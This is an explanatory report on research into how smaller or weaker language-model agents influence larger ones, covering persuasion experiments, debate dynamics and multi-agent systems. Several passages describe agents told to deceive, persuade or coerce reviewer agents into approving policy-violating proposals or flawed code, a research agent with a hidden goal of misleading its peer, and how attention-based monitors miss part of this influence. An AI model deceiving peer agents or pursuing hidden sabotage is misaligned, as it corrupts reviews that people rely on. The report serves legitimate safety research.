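# Can small specialized agents steer the larger AI models they interact with?

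## What it means for a small agent to steer a larger one

Many software systems now contain several language models that act on one another's messages, and these models can differ greatly in size and ability. Researchers have begun to measure how much the weaker models change what the stronger ones decide. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to argue for cooperation and gave it one seat in a five-member team. In each round, the team voted on whether to cooperate with a rival team or exploit it. A team of five unmodified models chose to cooperate in 24.8% of rounds, while a team with the trained agent in one seat did so in 62.2%.

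The four teammates ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model without the extra training, so this result shows an agent influencing others of its own size. Hsing and colleagues also placed the agent among copies of Mistral-Small-3.1, a somewhat larger model with 24 billion parameters. Cooperation rose from 36–46% to 52–79%, depending on the story used to frame the game, and results varied a lot between runs. How much further the effect extends, and how it works, depends on what the agents are and how messages pass between them.

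### Agents, context and messages

A language model is a neural network that reads text as short units called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the outcome and starts again. The report defines a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows.

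The context is everything the model reads at the moment it writes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists its usual contents as the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and the message history. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so one agent can affect another during a task only through the context. A peer's message is added there as tokens, like the rest of the text. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, write the receiver's output as a function *f*(*C*, *O*), where *C* is what the receiver already has about the task and *O* is what the peer produced. Influence is the effect of *O* on that output.

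Developers train models to treat text differently depending on its source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from third parties in the conversation. Rules like these mostly determine whose instructions a model follows. If a peer writes "the answer is B, because the contract expired in March", that is a claim rather than an instruction, and the receiving model still has to judge how far to believe it.

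### Why models of different sizes meet

A mixed population is a group of interacting agents that run on models of different size, family or training. The most obvious reason to build one is to save money. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA researchers, estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed to run a model with 70 to 175 billion. It argues that most calls inside an agent system are narrow and repetitive, so designers should use small models by default and save the large ones for work that needs general reasoning. *Dr. MAS* (2026) tested a version of this on search tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model checking the work of 3-billion-parameter models. The system performed almost as well as one built entirely from the 7-billion model, at 41.8% lower cost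 and with 31.6% less delay.

Individual users make the same tradeoff. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) told a coding assistant running on Fable, an expensive Anthropic model, to pick a suitable lower-power model for each coding task and run it as a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for one job. The main agent then works from what the subagent returns. In the designs that Anthropic describes, a subagent may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so a cheaper model in that role selects what the expensive one reads.

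*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) studies a multi-agent system that operates Android apps. Assigning a single role, the "Cortex", to an 8-billion-parameter model cut the system's success rate to 10%, about 69 percentage points below the standard configuration. The small model changed the outcome of the whole system by doing its job badly, which is different from persuading another agent.

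Specialization is the other engineering reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual case that a team of specialists, such as one agent trained on program code and another equipped to look up facts, outperforms any single generalist on complex work. Some evidence supports the claim about teams. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that groups of small models beat substantially larger single models across benchmarks in fact retrieval, science and mathematics, even when the large model had its own tools. The case for specialists looks weaker. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter generalist with two specialist models, one of them a 14-billion-parameter chemistry model, and the generalist typically did better in every domain. A label such as "chemistry agent" is therefore weak evidence that the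 agent knows more chemistry than the agents it works with.

Some mixed populations of agents form without anyone choosing the mix. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organization governs every agent, shared platforms where several organizations follow agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. In the last two, a company that deploys a strong model has little say over which agents it will meet. This situation is still mostly in the future. From conversations with firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that organizations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, although consumers' own agents were starting to appear as "users" of company services. Much of the evidence on mixed populations therefore comes from games and benchmarks.

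### How training shapes a small agent, and what "larger" means

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developers set by training it to predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrow set of examples or rewards. In its simplest form, the trainer collects examples of the desired output and adjusts the parameters until the model is more likely to produce those outputs.

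Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It leaves each original parameter matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, needs about 131,000, under 1% as many. According to the NVIDIA position paper, fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on graphics processors, so a developer can add a behaviour overnight. Hsing and colleagues made their cooperative agent with LoRA.

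Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked examples. The model tries many responses, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can be based on anything a computer can check, including whether a second model changed its answer. A trainer who uses that score rewards persuasion directly.

"Larger" can refer to parameter count or general ability. The two tend to rise together within one family and generation of models but can diverge elsewhere, as they did for the 7-billion-parameter generalist and the 14-billion-parameter chemistry model. The NVIDIA paper cites Microsoft's Phi-3 small, which has 7 billion parameters and matched models of up to 70 billion from the same generation on language understanding and code. Developers of many commercial models publish no parameter count, which leaves ability as the only basis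 for comparison. A small agent is the less capable participant in an interaction, usually a model of about 3 to 14 billion parameters and often fine-tuned for a single task. A larger model has more parameters or higher general ability, and when the two diverge, it matters which one an experiment varied. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the two participants, on a stated measure.

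### Steering as a comparison

A small agent steers another model when their interaction leads that model to make different decisions than it would have made without the agent. This comparison is necessary because a large model that agrees with a small one might have given the same answer anyway, and one that changes its answer may have done so by chance, since language models pick their words partly at random.

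Laustsen and colleagues handle the randomness by repetition. They ask the receiver, the model whose decision may change, to label a text ten times alone and ten times after it has read a peer's opposing label and explanation. For a label *y* that the peer argues for, the shift is

Δ = *p*(*y* after reading the peer) − *p*(*y* alone).

If a receiver on its own calls a remark sarcastic in two runs out of ten, and in nine out of ten after a peer argues that it is sarcastic, the shift is 0.7. A negative shift, called backfire, means that the receiver gave its original label more often after the opposing message. The influence score for a pair of models averages the positive shifts over many texts. Laustsen and colleagues count backfire separately so that negative shifts cannot cancel out positive ones.

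Laustsen and colleagues found that the receiver almost never changed its answer when the peer agreed with it, so being asked to reconsider does not by itself explain the shifts. Choosing a baseline is harder in group experiments, where the small agent could be removed, replaced with an ordinary model, or kept in the group but silent. Each option gives a different estimate of its effect.

The definition leaves out proxy-tuning because the large model never reads or answers anything the small one wrote. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, which adds the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned output scores to the large model's own scores at every token.

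### Information, argument, incentives and votes

When a decision changes after two agents meet, several different things may have happened, and experiments do not always keep them apart.

A small agent may steer a larger one by giving it new information. For example, a subagent that has read forty files and reports that a certain function is never used gives the main agent a good reason to change its plan. The small agent needs little cleverness to do this, but it must have access to something the main agent has not seen, and the main agent must trust the report enough to act on it.

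In persuasion by argument, both sides start with the same evidence. In the labelling experiments, for example, both models have read the text, and the peer can add only its verdict and its reasons. The reasons may have less effect than one would expect. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the explanations and showed only labels, Llama 70B still moved toward the label of Qwen 72B, a model of about the same size. The influence score was 0.45, compared with 0.53 when explanations were included. Most of the movement therefore required no argument, only the knowledge that another reader disagreed, which is itself a small amount of information.

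An agent can also steer another agent by changing its incentives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximize its own profit. The sellers had no private channel between them, but they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. A seller gains nothing by cutting its price if a rival will match every cut, even if nobody has argued for high prices or revealed a new fact about the goods. Following a rule like "always match" takes very little ability, so one might expect model size to matter least when an agent steers through incentives.

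Finally, an agent may hold a vote. Under majority rule in a team of five, a member that always votes the same way needs only two more votes to carry the decision. To test how much of their trained agent's effect came from its vote, Hsing and colleagues let it announce its vote but not give reasons. Cooperation was 38%, compared with 24.8% for the unmodified team and 62.2% with full discussion. Roughly 13 points of the gain of about 37 therefore came from the agent's vote and its announcement, and 24 from its arguments. Strictly, the vote itself isn't steering, because it changes the team's decision without changing any other model's.

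### Size, and telling good influence from bad

One question throughout the evidence is whether a model's influence depends on its size. If strong models mostly disregard much weaker ones, an attacker gains little by adding a weak agent to a shared system, but a trusted weak model is also of little use as an adviser or monitor. If size hardly matters, small agents could be both dangerous and useful in these roles. A fair test has to vary the sizes of the sender and the receiver separately, because a large shift may come from a persuasive sender or from a receiver that yields to any sender. The test should preferably stay within one model family, since models from different companies differ in much more than size. Laustsen and colleagues did this with pairs from Google's Gemma family (4 and 27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen (7 and 72 billion).

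The other question is whether the model being steered can accept good influence while refusing bad influence. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) calls persuasion positive when it moves a model from a wrong answer to a right one, and negative when it does the reverse. In its experiments, training a model only to resist persuasion made it much worse at accepting corrections.

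Anthropic tested both sides of the problem on its own models. In one experiment, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and its reports overlapped enough with the others' for a careful listener to catch it. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5, a stronger model, stayed near 0.85. The lying scout was only a script, which suggests that a source doesn't need intelligence to mislead a model. In the other experiment, groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one, and the decisive facts were split among individual members, who had to speak up and be believed. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent given all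 the facts scored close to 100%.

Anthropic concludes that adjusting a model's general level of trust can't fix both failures, because a model made more sceptical of liars also becomes more sceptical of the lone member who is right. That seems correct, but the same model did best on both tests, so the ability to judge sources can improve separately. An influence score can't detect that ability, because it counts a shift toward a mistake the same as a shift toward the truth. Detecting it requires tasks with known answers and peers that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

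## How one message from a smaller peer changes a larger model's answer

Laustsen and colleagues studied the simplest contact between two agents, in which one reads a single message from the other once. They used 238,682 short texts and questions and seven models with downloadable weights. They measured how far a model's answer shifts after it reads a message from a peer that disagrees, and whether either model's size predicts the shift.

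### Two rounds and a score

Each of the three tasks has two possible labels. The model decides whether a statement is positive or negative, whether the answer to a commonsense question is yes or no, or whether a remark is sarcastic or literal. Sentiment is the easiest because the wording usually reveals it. Sarcasm, which people also struggle to detect, is the hardest because the remarks are short and come without the surrounding conversation.

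In the first round, each model independently labels the same text and writes a short explanation. In the second, the receiver rereads the text along with its own label and explanation and the peer's opposing label and explanation, then gives a final label. After ten runs of each round, the experimenters swap the models' roles and repeat the process on the same texts.

For a single text, the influence score adds the positive shifts toward both labels, *y* and its opposite *z*:

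Δ = [*p*(*y* after a peer argues for *y*) − *p*(*y* alone)] + [*p*(*z* after a peer argues for *z*) − *p*(*z* alone)].

Suppose a receiver working alone calls a remark sarcastic in 1 of 10 trials and literal in the other 9. After a peer argues for "sarcastic", it calls the remark sarcastic in 8 of 10 trials, a shift of 0.7. After a peer argues for "literal", it calls the remark literal in all 10, a shift of 0.1. The score for this remark is the sum of the two shifts, 0.8. The maximum is 1, because the receiver could shift by at most 0.9 toward "sarcastic" and 0.1 toward "literal". A score of 1 would mean that the receiver always chooses the label the peer argues for.

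Many texts allow only half of this test. If the receiver always answers "literal" and the peer always answers "sarcastic", the test can't show how the receiver would respond to a peer arguing for "literal". Laustsen and colleagues sort the texts into seven combinations, according to which labels each model produced in its ten trials. They average the score within each combination, then average across the combinations with equal weight, regardless of how many texts each one holds. Backfire is also limited to certain texts, those where the receiver's answers varied, because a receiver that already gives the same label in all ten trials can't give it more often.

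### The receiver matters more than the peer

Most pairings of the largest models from each family (Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b) scored above 0.5, and some scored above 0.75. A model's susceptibility is its average score as a receiver, and its persuasiveness is its average score as a peer. Across models and tasks, the standard deviation was 0.19 for susceptibility and 0.10 for persuasiveness, so the outcome depended about twice as much on which model read the message as on which model wrote it.

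Gemma 27B was the most susceptible receiver on every task, with scores from 0.78 to 0.89. It was also one of the most consistent models when it worked alone. It gave the same label in all ten trials on roughly 98% of the sarcasm texts according to the paper's table of first-round labels, or 99.95% according to the paper's text. The least consistent model, gpt-oss-20b, gave mixed labels on 58% of those texts and had the lowest susceptibility on the task, at 0.28. Pooled over models and tasks, the rank correlation between consistency and susceptibility was 0.61, so more consistent models tended to be easier to sway, contrary to what one might expect. The pattern is loose, since there were only four receivers.

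The sarcasm labels suggest why. Gemma 27B called about 92% of the remarks sarcastic every time, although only around half of them were. This looks more like a default answer than a judgment about each remark, and a default can stay stable until something in the context contradicts it. Someone who uses repeated sampling to choose a "confident" model for a mixed population may therefore choose one that is easy to steer.

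A model can also be persuasive without being resistant to persuasion. Gemma 27B scored high on persuasiveness as a peer but was the easiest model to sway. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in longer conversations. Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant when the other side argued for misinformation.

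### Whether a larger peer persuades better

To test the effect of size, Laustsen and colleagues paired a small and a large model from the same family. Averaged over all pairs, the larger models were more persuasive, but most of that advantage came from pairs in which a model was paired with a copy of itself. In the mixed pairs, the larger model had no consistent advantage. The table shows influence scores on the sarcasm task, averaged over the seven combinations in their detailed results.

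| Family | Small peer, large receiver | Large peer, small receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (4B and 27B) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama (8B and 70B) | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Qwen (7B and 72B) | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The small Gemma and Llama models influenced the larger models in their families about as much as the larger models influenced them. The small Qwen model did not, and it did little better on the other two tasks, with 0.24 on commonsense questions and 0.30 on sentiment. Some of these figures depend on weighting every combination equally. Llama's 0.47, for example, gives combinations of 7 and 20 texts the same weight as three combinations of 7,000 texts each. Weighting by the number of texts would give about 0.57.

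The two columns differ in the receiver as well as the peer, so a better comparison keeps the receiver fixed. On remarks where both models had produced both labels, Llama 70B scored 0.57 with the 8B model as its peer and 0.51 with a copy of itself. Gemma 27B scored 0.92 with the smaller Gemma and 0.97 with its copy, and Qwen 72B scored 0.21 with the smaller Qwen and 0.43 with its copy. Using a small peer instead of a large one reduced the peer's influence little or not at all in two families and halved it in the third, although the small-peer figures for Gemma and Qwen come from only 156 and 110 texts.

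Small peers also caused more backfire, clearly in Gemma and Qwen and less so in Llama. Among the four largest models, it occurred in about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense questions and 7% on sentiment, and for some pairs the rate passed 40%. Qwen 72B was the most prone to it. On the wavering texts from the sarcasm task, its backfire score was −0.55 against the 7B peer and −0.29 against a copy of itself. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that a poor justification makes a receiver more confident in its own answer. This fits the results, but they did not test it by varying the quality of the explanations.

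The clearest case of a smaller model moving a larger one involved two models from different families. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b moved Llama 70B by 0.58, while Llama 70B moved it by only 0.11. Parameter count is probably a bad measure of ability here, since gpt-oss-20b is the more recent model. It also wrote longer explanations, averaging 23 words to Llama's 7. Laustsen and colleagues did not pair the smallest models with large ones from other families, so these results don't show how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen would fare against Llama 70B.

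A peer with a large influence score can make the receiving model more or less accurate. Reading a peer's message improved performance most on sarcasm, where the models had been worst, and mostly reduced it on sentiment, where they had less to learn. Small models gained more from large peers than large models did from small ones. A small peer can therefore change a larger model's answers without improving them much.

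### What protects an answer

Laustsen and colleagues changed parts of the second-round prompt to see what kept the receiver close to its first answer. They did this on the sarcasm task, mainly with Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In the standard setup, Llama 70B moves toward Qwen 72B with a score of 0.53, while Qwen 72B moves toward Llama 70B with a score of only 0.13 and has a backfire score of −0.58.

Removing the receiver's own earlier answer from the prompt raised Qwen 72B's influence score from 0.13 to 0.76 and almost eliminated its backfire. Llama 70B's score stayed at 0.53. Qwen's apparent resistance came from having its previous answer in the context, and without it Qwen was more susceptible than Llama. A developer who passes agents only the latest message, perhaps to save tokens, could remove that protection without noticing.

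Removing both the receiver's and the peer's explanations had a similar effect on Qwen 72B, raising its score to 0.53. Llama 70B moved slightly less than before. Because both explanations were removed at once, this variant doesn't show which removal mattered. Given the result without any earlier answer, Qwen 72B probably kept its answer because it could see its own reasons, and Llama's reasons were probably too thin to outweigh them.

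In the last variant, the experimenters paired Llama 70B with gpt-oss-20b and swapped their answers, so that each model saw its own label and explanation presented as the peer's, and the peer's presented as its own. Llama 70B's score fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and gpt-oss-20b's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models leaned toward the text that gpt-oss-20b had written, whether it was presented as their own or as the peer's. For this pair, the content of the explanation mattered more than which model it was attributed to. Changing the peer's sampling temperature, which controls how random its wording is, made almost no difference.

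### Tracing the change inside the receiver

An experiment on peer messages needs to separate their effect from that of a second attempt. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) do this by comparing debates with a solo baseline. In the debates, three copies of one model answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. In the baseline, called reflection, each copy reconsiders the question for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' responses, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the messages. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety.

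The researchers first tested when the answer changes. For each response that ended in a new answer, they went back to the point where the model had read its peers' messages but had written nothing, forced it to answer immediately, and checked whether it already gave the new answer. Qwen did so in 65.4% of cases after debate and 22.3% after reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. The new answer could therefore often be recovered before the model had written any reasoning. Someone who reads the transcript to find out why the model changed its answer may be reading a justification for a change that had already happened.

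The answer present immediately after reading could still be easily disturbed. Inserting, before the forced answer, reasoning that Qwen had written for an unrelated question shrank the gap between debate and reflection from 43 points to 4.6. Neutral filler of the same length changed little.

Batra and colleagues also split each message into its answer and its reasoning. They measured the model's preference for the peer's answer over its own previous one as a difference in log-probabilities:

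*m* = log *p*(peer's answer) − log *p*(own previous answer).

For Qwen, showing only the peers' answers raised *m* by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of switching by about 1.8. Showing only their reasoning raised it by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. This seems to conflict with Llama 70B's behaviour in the labelling experiments, where a bare label produced most of the effect. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since a mathematics problem leaves much more to explain than a sarcasm label does. The reasoning-only messages also omitted only the line stating the final answer, which a reader could presumably infer from the rest.

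A message's influence also depended on who was named as its source. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the receiver's own previous response, *m* moved toward that response by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the same text to another position in the prompt shifted *m* by about 0.03 at most. This is consistent with what happened to Qwen 72B when it could no longer see its earlier answer. A stated record of being right or wrong on similar questions also changed a message's influence, and in all three models it had more effect than a professional title.

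To find how the peer's message influences the answer, the researchers blocked all of the larger model's attention to it. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model, while processing one token, draws on information from earlier tokens. If the message affects the answer only through attention, this block should have the same effect as deleting the message. It did in Llama and Gemma, where the answer moved back somewhat further than it did when filler replaced the message. In Qwen, the block removed only 80% of the effect. Three-quarters of Qwen's layers use a different mechanism, which carries a running summary of the text forward and is not affected by the block. A monitor that looked only at attention would miss about a fifth of the peer's influence on such a model.

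All of this evidence comes from models of similar size talking to copies of themselves. It explains how a message affects the model that receives it, but the size of the effect could change if one model is more capable than the other. How repeated exchanges affect the whole group's accuracy is a separate question.

### Whether stronger receivers resist

The labelling experiments cover only one exchange and two possible answers. Every model was quantized, with its parameters stored at reduced precision to save memory. None had more than 72 billion parameters, and none was close to the strongest models available when the work appeared. Extending the results to those models requires an assumption about whether resistance grows with ability.

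Other studies of open models disagree on whether larger models are more resistant to influence. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, cites earlier research by Zhao and colleagues as finding that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani showed twelve models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 adopted it 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the average from 13.3% to 6.7%. By contrast, *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B went along with a majority in 8% of cases and the much larger Qwen3.6-27B in 39%. The two models come from different Qwen releases, so size is not their only difference, but the result doesn't support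 a simple rule that larger models are harder to sway.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested commercial frontier models in situations closer to office work. In three of their five settings, one agent asks for approval of something that should be rejected: a proposal that breaks a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a report that departs from its registered research plan. A second agent reviews the request against the relevant documents. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the approval rates with those from runs in which it simply submitted the request. Six models served as the persuader and three as the reviewer, with 100 runs for each pairing and scenario.

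Averaged over these three settings, instructions to deceive raised approval by 31 percentage points, instructions to persuade by 19 and instructions to coerce by 6. Some of the increase comes from having more chances, because persuaders sent up to four messages while the comparison runs stopped at the reviewer's first decision. Persuasion and deception also overlapped in practice, since 57% of the persuasion conversations contained a false claim even though the prompt forbade making things up.

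The averages hide large differences between reviewers. In the data-protection setting, instructions to persuade raised approval by an average of 28 points with GPT-5.4 Mini as the reviewer and 23 with Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it by 3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deception widened the gap. When Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to deceive the reviewer, approval rose by 85 points with Gemma and fell by 10 with Sonnet. These results could suggest that strong reviewers can't be swayed.

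The code reviews contradict that. Persuasion moved Sonnet 4.6 by an average of 23 points there, close to GPT-5.4 Mini's 25, and one persuader, Claude Opus 4.6, moved Sonnet by 57. The difference is probably that the data-protection reviewer could check claims against the policy. In the code reviews, persuaders often made claims about how the software would be deployed, such as which traffic would reach it, that nothing in the reviewer's documents confirmed or contradicted. Smith and colleagues found reviewers repeating such claims as fact when they approved.

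These results also suggest that the receiver matters most only for some tasks and models. In code review, the average effect of persuasion ranged from 23 to 34 points across reviewers, but from 5 points for Grok 4.20 to 48 for Opus 4.6 across persuaders. In the data-protection setting, the reviewer made slightly more difference than the persuader. Some of the spread between persuaders arose because certain models refused to use their assigned tactic.

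Most of the persuaders in those settings were strong models working on equal or weaker ones. A fifth setting comes closer to the reverse. Two research agents work on the same problem and share a forum, and one has a hidden goal of drawing the other into an unproductive line of research. Against Sonnet 4.6, the lighter models had very little effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did not increase the rate of redirection, OpenAI's o4-mini raised it by 1 point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it by 3. The capability gap does not fully explain these results, because the full GPT-5.4 raised the rate by only 7 points, while Grok 4.1 Fast raised it by 35 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 67. Stronger models were not reliably better at this, and a weak result from one small model is poor evidence of how another would do.

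The most recent models tested as receivers are six from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 generations, in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They asked each model a hundred times to fill a blank in a sentence, to learn which words it favoured. They then asked it to choose between candidate words, first without a message and then with a line saying that one other participant had picked the less favoured word. The line gave only that participant's choice, with no reasons and no description of the participant.

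Telling a model that another participant had chosen a word raised that word's share of the model's choices by 22 points on average if the model already used the word on its own. One test sentence described a new pupil who feels a deep sense of something despite a warm welcome, and the model had to choose the missing word. Choosing between "loneliness" and "isolation", GPT-6 Sol picked "isolation" in 41 of 100 trials on its own and in 81 after reading that someone else had chosen it. When the reported word was "comfort", the model never picked it. Across all six models, words far in meaning from the model's own choice gained essentially nothing. As in the earlier generation, a report could also make a model use the word less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described an empty gallery as "deserted" in 43 trials on its own, but in only 23 after reading that another participant had chosen that word.

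Near-synonyms are a weak test of influence, because a model can switch from one good answer to another without giving a worse one. The result fits the code reviews, where a strong receiver changed its position on points its documents left open. It differs from the labelling experiments, in which older models regularly switched to the opposite answer, though those models also read an explanation. Newer receivers seem to resist a lone peer whose answer contradicts their own, but they can still be moved between answers they already find plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that several small steps, each plausible given the model's current answer, might therefore lead it to an answer it would have rejected at the start, though they did not test this.

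## What weaker members do to a group debate

When several models debate a question, each one reads the answers the others gave in the previous round. A weak member can therefore affect a strong one directly, by disagreeing with it, or indirectly, by changing a third member's answer. In ordinary debate experiments, no member has a hidden goal or any training in persuasion, so any harm a weak member does comes from honest mistakes.

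### The debate protocol

In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasons. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasons alongside its own and writes a revised answer. After a fixed number of these rounds, often two to five, the answer most agents hold becomes the group's answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), which uses a typical prompt, instructs each agent to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. Oversight debate differs in that two strong models defend assigned sides and a weaker model picks the winner.

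A debate should be compared with a vote on the members' first answers, because voting alone can improve accuracy. If three members are each right on 80% of questions and err independently, all three are right on 51.2% and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. Real models share many of their errors, which shrinks the gain. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Wynn and colleagues found that three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 81.4% by voting, no better than a single copy's 82.6%.

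### Answers gained and answers lost

Suppose the members of a group are right on 80 questions out of 100. Discussion leads them to abandon 10% of their right answers and to correct 30% of their wrong ones. They lose 8 answers and gain 6, so they finish at 78, even though they correct errors at three times the rate at which they make new ones. In general, if *a* is the accuracy before a round, *c* the share of right answers that turn wrong, and *g* the share of wrong answers that turn right, the accuracy afterwards is

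*a*′ = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*g*.

A round of debate helps only if *g*/*c* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the group's accuracy before the round, *g* is the share of wrong answers that the round corrects, and *c* is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. At 80% accuracy, *g* has to be more than four times *c*. At 50% it only has to be larger than *c*, and at 20% it only has to be more than a quarter of *c*. If both rates stay constant, accuracy drifts toward *g*/(*g* + *c*). When *g* is three times *c*, that is 75%, so debate would help a group that started at 60% and hurt one that started at 80%. Weak members can make a round more likely to hurt strong ones, because they bring wrong answers to questions the strong members had right and less often have the right answer to questions the strong members got wrong.

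Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked what would happen if agents did nothing but count one another's answers. In their model, an agent keeps a tally of support for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its tally. After a round, it adds one to the tally for every answer it has read, including its own. Let *p* be the agent's probability of giving the right answer, *S* the total of its tallies, *n* the number of answers it reads, and *q* the average probability of a right answer among the agents that wrote them. The agent can expect to read *nq* right answers, so its expected probability after the round is

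(*Sp* + *nq*)/(*S* + *n*).

When *q* equals *p*, as in a group of identical agents who all read one another, this is also *p*. Any single debate may raise or lower belief in the right answer, but on average debate leaves it unchanged. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The same formula applies to a mixed group. Suppose one strong agent has a probability of 0.8 and two weak agents have 0.5, each with tallies that add up to 3. After one round, the strong agent's expected probability falls to 0.7 and each weak agent's rises to 0.55, while the group's average stays at 0.6.

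The proof is sound, but real agents also read reasons, and in experiments by Batra and colleagues, the reasons moved one model further than the answers alone did. The theorem is best read as a baseline that a debate can beat only if its members respond more to right answers than to wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues found little sign that debate helps small models more than a simple vote does. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1%, a vote on the first answers 76.9%, and the best of nine debate formats 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The gap between voting and debate was widest on arithmetic problems, where one copy of Qwen scored 81.4% and a vote 99%, but the group scored 76% after two rounds of full discussion and 67% after five. A vote cancels errors when members make different ones, and members who have read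 one another's work probably make more of the same errors.

When the experimenters froze every right answer as soon as an agent produced it, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This requires knowing the answers in advance. Without that knowledge, they could instead have each agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, which reached 75%, slightly below a plain vote.

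### When the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones

Those groups contained only copies of one model, but Wynn and colleagues built groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which alone scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. Llama and Mistral are nearly the same size, so "weaker" here refers to ability, not parameter count. The groups debated for two rounds on 100 questions each from MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the experiment was repeated five times. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a vote on the first answers and the accuracy after debate.

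| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

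A group of three Llama models lost about 4 points by debating. Replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss on every test, even though two of the three models were still the stronger Llama. The same swap did much less harm to a group with a GPT-4o-mini majority. Its losses of 2.2, 2.0 and 0.4 points are no bigger than the measurement uncertainty (standard errors of about 1 to 3 points). The evidence that a weak minority harms a stronger majority is therefore good for Llama but limited for GPT-4o-mini.

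When one strong model debated two weaker ones, the effect on the group's accuracy depended on the weaker models. With GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals, accuracy on MMLU fell to 58.8%, 24 points below GPT-4o-mini's score alone. With two Llamas in place of the Mistrals, debate raised accuracy on both MMLU and GSM8K. Perhaps Llama can recognize a correct solution that it could not have found and Mistral cannot, but the experiment did not test this directly.

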